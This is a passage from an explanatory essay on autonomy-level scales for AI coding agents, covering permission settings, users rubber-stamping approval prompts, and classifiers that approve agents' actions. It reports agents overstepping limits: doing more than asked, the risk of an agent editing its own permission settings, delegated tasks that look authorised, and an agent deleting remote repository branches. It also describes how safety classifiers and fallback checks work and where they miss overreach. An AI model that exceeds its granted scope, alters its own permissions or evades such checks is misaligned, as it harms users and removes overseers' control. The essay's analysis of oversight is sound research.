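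The same problem arises with real products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used agents and found that most operate across a range of levels. Its entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives a rating of "L1-L4", four of the five levels, because the agent can work much like a simple chatbot or take many steps without approval, depending on its settings. Business platforms are often at Levels 1 to 2 while an employee designs an agent and at Levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running.

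Converting between scales adds another uncertainty. Staufer and colleagues' index treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy Level 3, where a system does most of the work and asks a person about critical decisions, as equivalent to Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' five-role scale. That description sounds more like Level 4 on the five-role scale, where the user is an approver. Feng co-wrote both the index and the five-role scale, so unfamiliarity with the definitions probably doesn't explain the apparent mismatch.

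### Permissions that change during the task

J3016 classifies a feature by its design, which a driver normally can't change while driving, but users of coding agents often change the agent's permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts in OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI that ask the user to widen those permissions partway through a task. Other tools let the user approve a kind of action for the whole session, so one click can replace dozens of later decisions.

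Permissions can also depend on where the agent is working. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents edit files freely in the user's project folders but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. One reason is that the agent's own settings are stored there, and an agent that could edit them without asking might change its own permissions and therefore its level.

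The software may relax its checks without an explicit request. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that learns from its user's approvals. In a simulation, one artificial user approved 19 of 20 requests. The agent inferred that the user preferred fewer interruptions and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans, although signs of serious risk could still trigger a check. This is convenient if the user reads the requests, but a user who approves them without reading could give the agent the same freedom.

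A record of who approves what also doesn't show whether the agent is doing only what it was asked to do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the folders they were allowed to use but did more than anyone had asked. Permission to edit every file in a project is much broader than a request to fix one error, and the scales of user roles don't classify that difference separately.

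### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

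Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this change removes the approvals of Level 4 but doesn't produce Level 5, where the user can only watch or switch the agent off. Some of the difference may also arise because people who dislike the product stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

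Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that other companies built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. These figures are less certain, because Anthropic could see each action but not the whole system around it. A company might review the results later, for example, or an apparent financial trade might be a simulation.

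Later figures for Claude Code show users granting it more freedom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Most of these rules covered programs that can run almost any code, so a rule that looked narrow could remove most of the protection.

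How much independence programmers allow coding agents depends more on the programmer than on the kind of work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents about how much independence they allowed in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between programmers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1 per cent. The remaining 70 per cent includes measurement error and individual habits, such as one programmer trusting agents with tests but not with security. Wu and colleagues had meant to use the five user roles, but people in their pilot found them slow and difficult to interpret, so the final survey used a simple five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

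### Approval without reading

Feng and colleagues foresaw that approvers at Level 4 might stop paying attention, and listed "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem. Their scale still gives an agent the same level whether its user studies each request or approves each one within a second.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users evidently read some requests more critically than others, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

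Anthropic tested attention directly in a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also testing the case for a product it sells. Even if people refused three times as often when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

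Programmers who check their agent's code carefully are not much safer than those who don't. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the finished code doesn't reveal everything the agent did along the way, such as opening a file of passwords. People who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more without close review.

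Poor approval prompts also contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as when it showed a short command that would run a long hidden script. Even a user who reads such a prompt carefully can't give informed consent.

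### Agents that supervise agents

Anthropic responded by replacing most approval prompts with a second AI system. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to asking the user for approval. The agent can therefore move from automated to human approval during a task without anyone changing a setting.

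Feng and colleagues allow a user to be an AI, so their scale is better suited to this case than most. But they define the user as whoever made the original request, so the scale has no role for the classifier, which approves actions but requested nothing. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) includes "agent-approving agents" among the new working methods for programmers.

The user of the three agents that test the shop's software is the main coding agent. If it directs their every action, they are Level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, even though no person may be involved in their work. A buyer who reads "Level 1" as "a human is in charge" would be wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem. Inside a delegated agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task no person wanted can look fully authorised. Anthropic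 therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and checks the delegated agent's actions before the results come back.

Auto mode also casts doubt on using levels to measure risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Replacing a human approver with a classifier reduces human involvement, which would normally raise the level. Yet in Anthropic's experiment the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. The classifier would compare less favourably with an attentive human. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and Anthropic conceded that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with it.

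Assigning an agent a level does not guarantee how it will behave. Anthropic has disclosed that one of its agents misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code repository.

### Which faults came back

The new scales still overlap because, like the old ones, they combine different properties in a single ranking. Feng and colleagues' levels combine what the agent asks of its user with what the user can do, much as Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list combined permission with reporting. Some of the gaps are new, since nobody in 1978 needed a category for a classifier that approves another program's commands.

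People who consider the categories immature can point to one clear improvement, which is the separation of what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. This removes a confusion, and Zheng and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure that a company can follow. But *Data Agents* and Mirsky's scale combine the two again, and participants in Wu and colleagues' pilot struggled with the scale that kept the two separate. So far, the field has produced more scales without agreeing on definitions.

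The evidence on approvals partly supports the critics who think levels are the wrong model. A level defined as "the user approves" is a poor guide to safety when users' attention falls from one prompt to the next and some prompts hide what a command does. Better prompts might improve safety a great deal without changing the level. But Anthropic's experiment found a large difference between a human and a software approver, so it is still useful to ask who does which job, even if a number from 1 to 5 describes that division poorly.

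Coding agents are the strongest evidence for a limited version of the claim that autonomy is not a technical property. A user can move the same program from Level 1 to Level 4 by changing a setting. As with NASA's Mars rovers, much of this autonomy depends on what people permit the system to do, and with coding agents that permission can change with the user, the task and the moment. Osmani therefore asks what level is appropriate for a task and what checks would justify it.

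Levels can still serve as conventions. A company can use A3 in its own rules if it defines the term and lists the actions it covers, as TGP does for its own levels. For the shop's coding agent, a short list would be more useful than any of the five classifications: the agent may edit specified folders, must ask a named person before deleting records, and may not give other agents more authority than it has.
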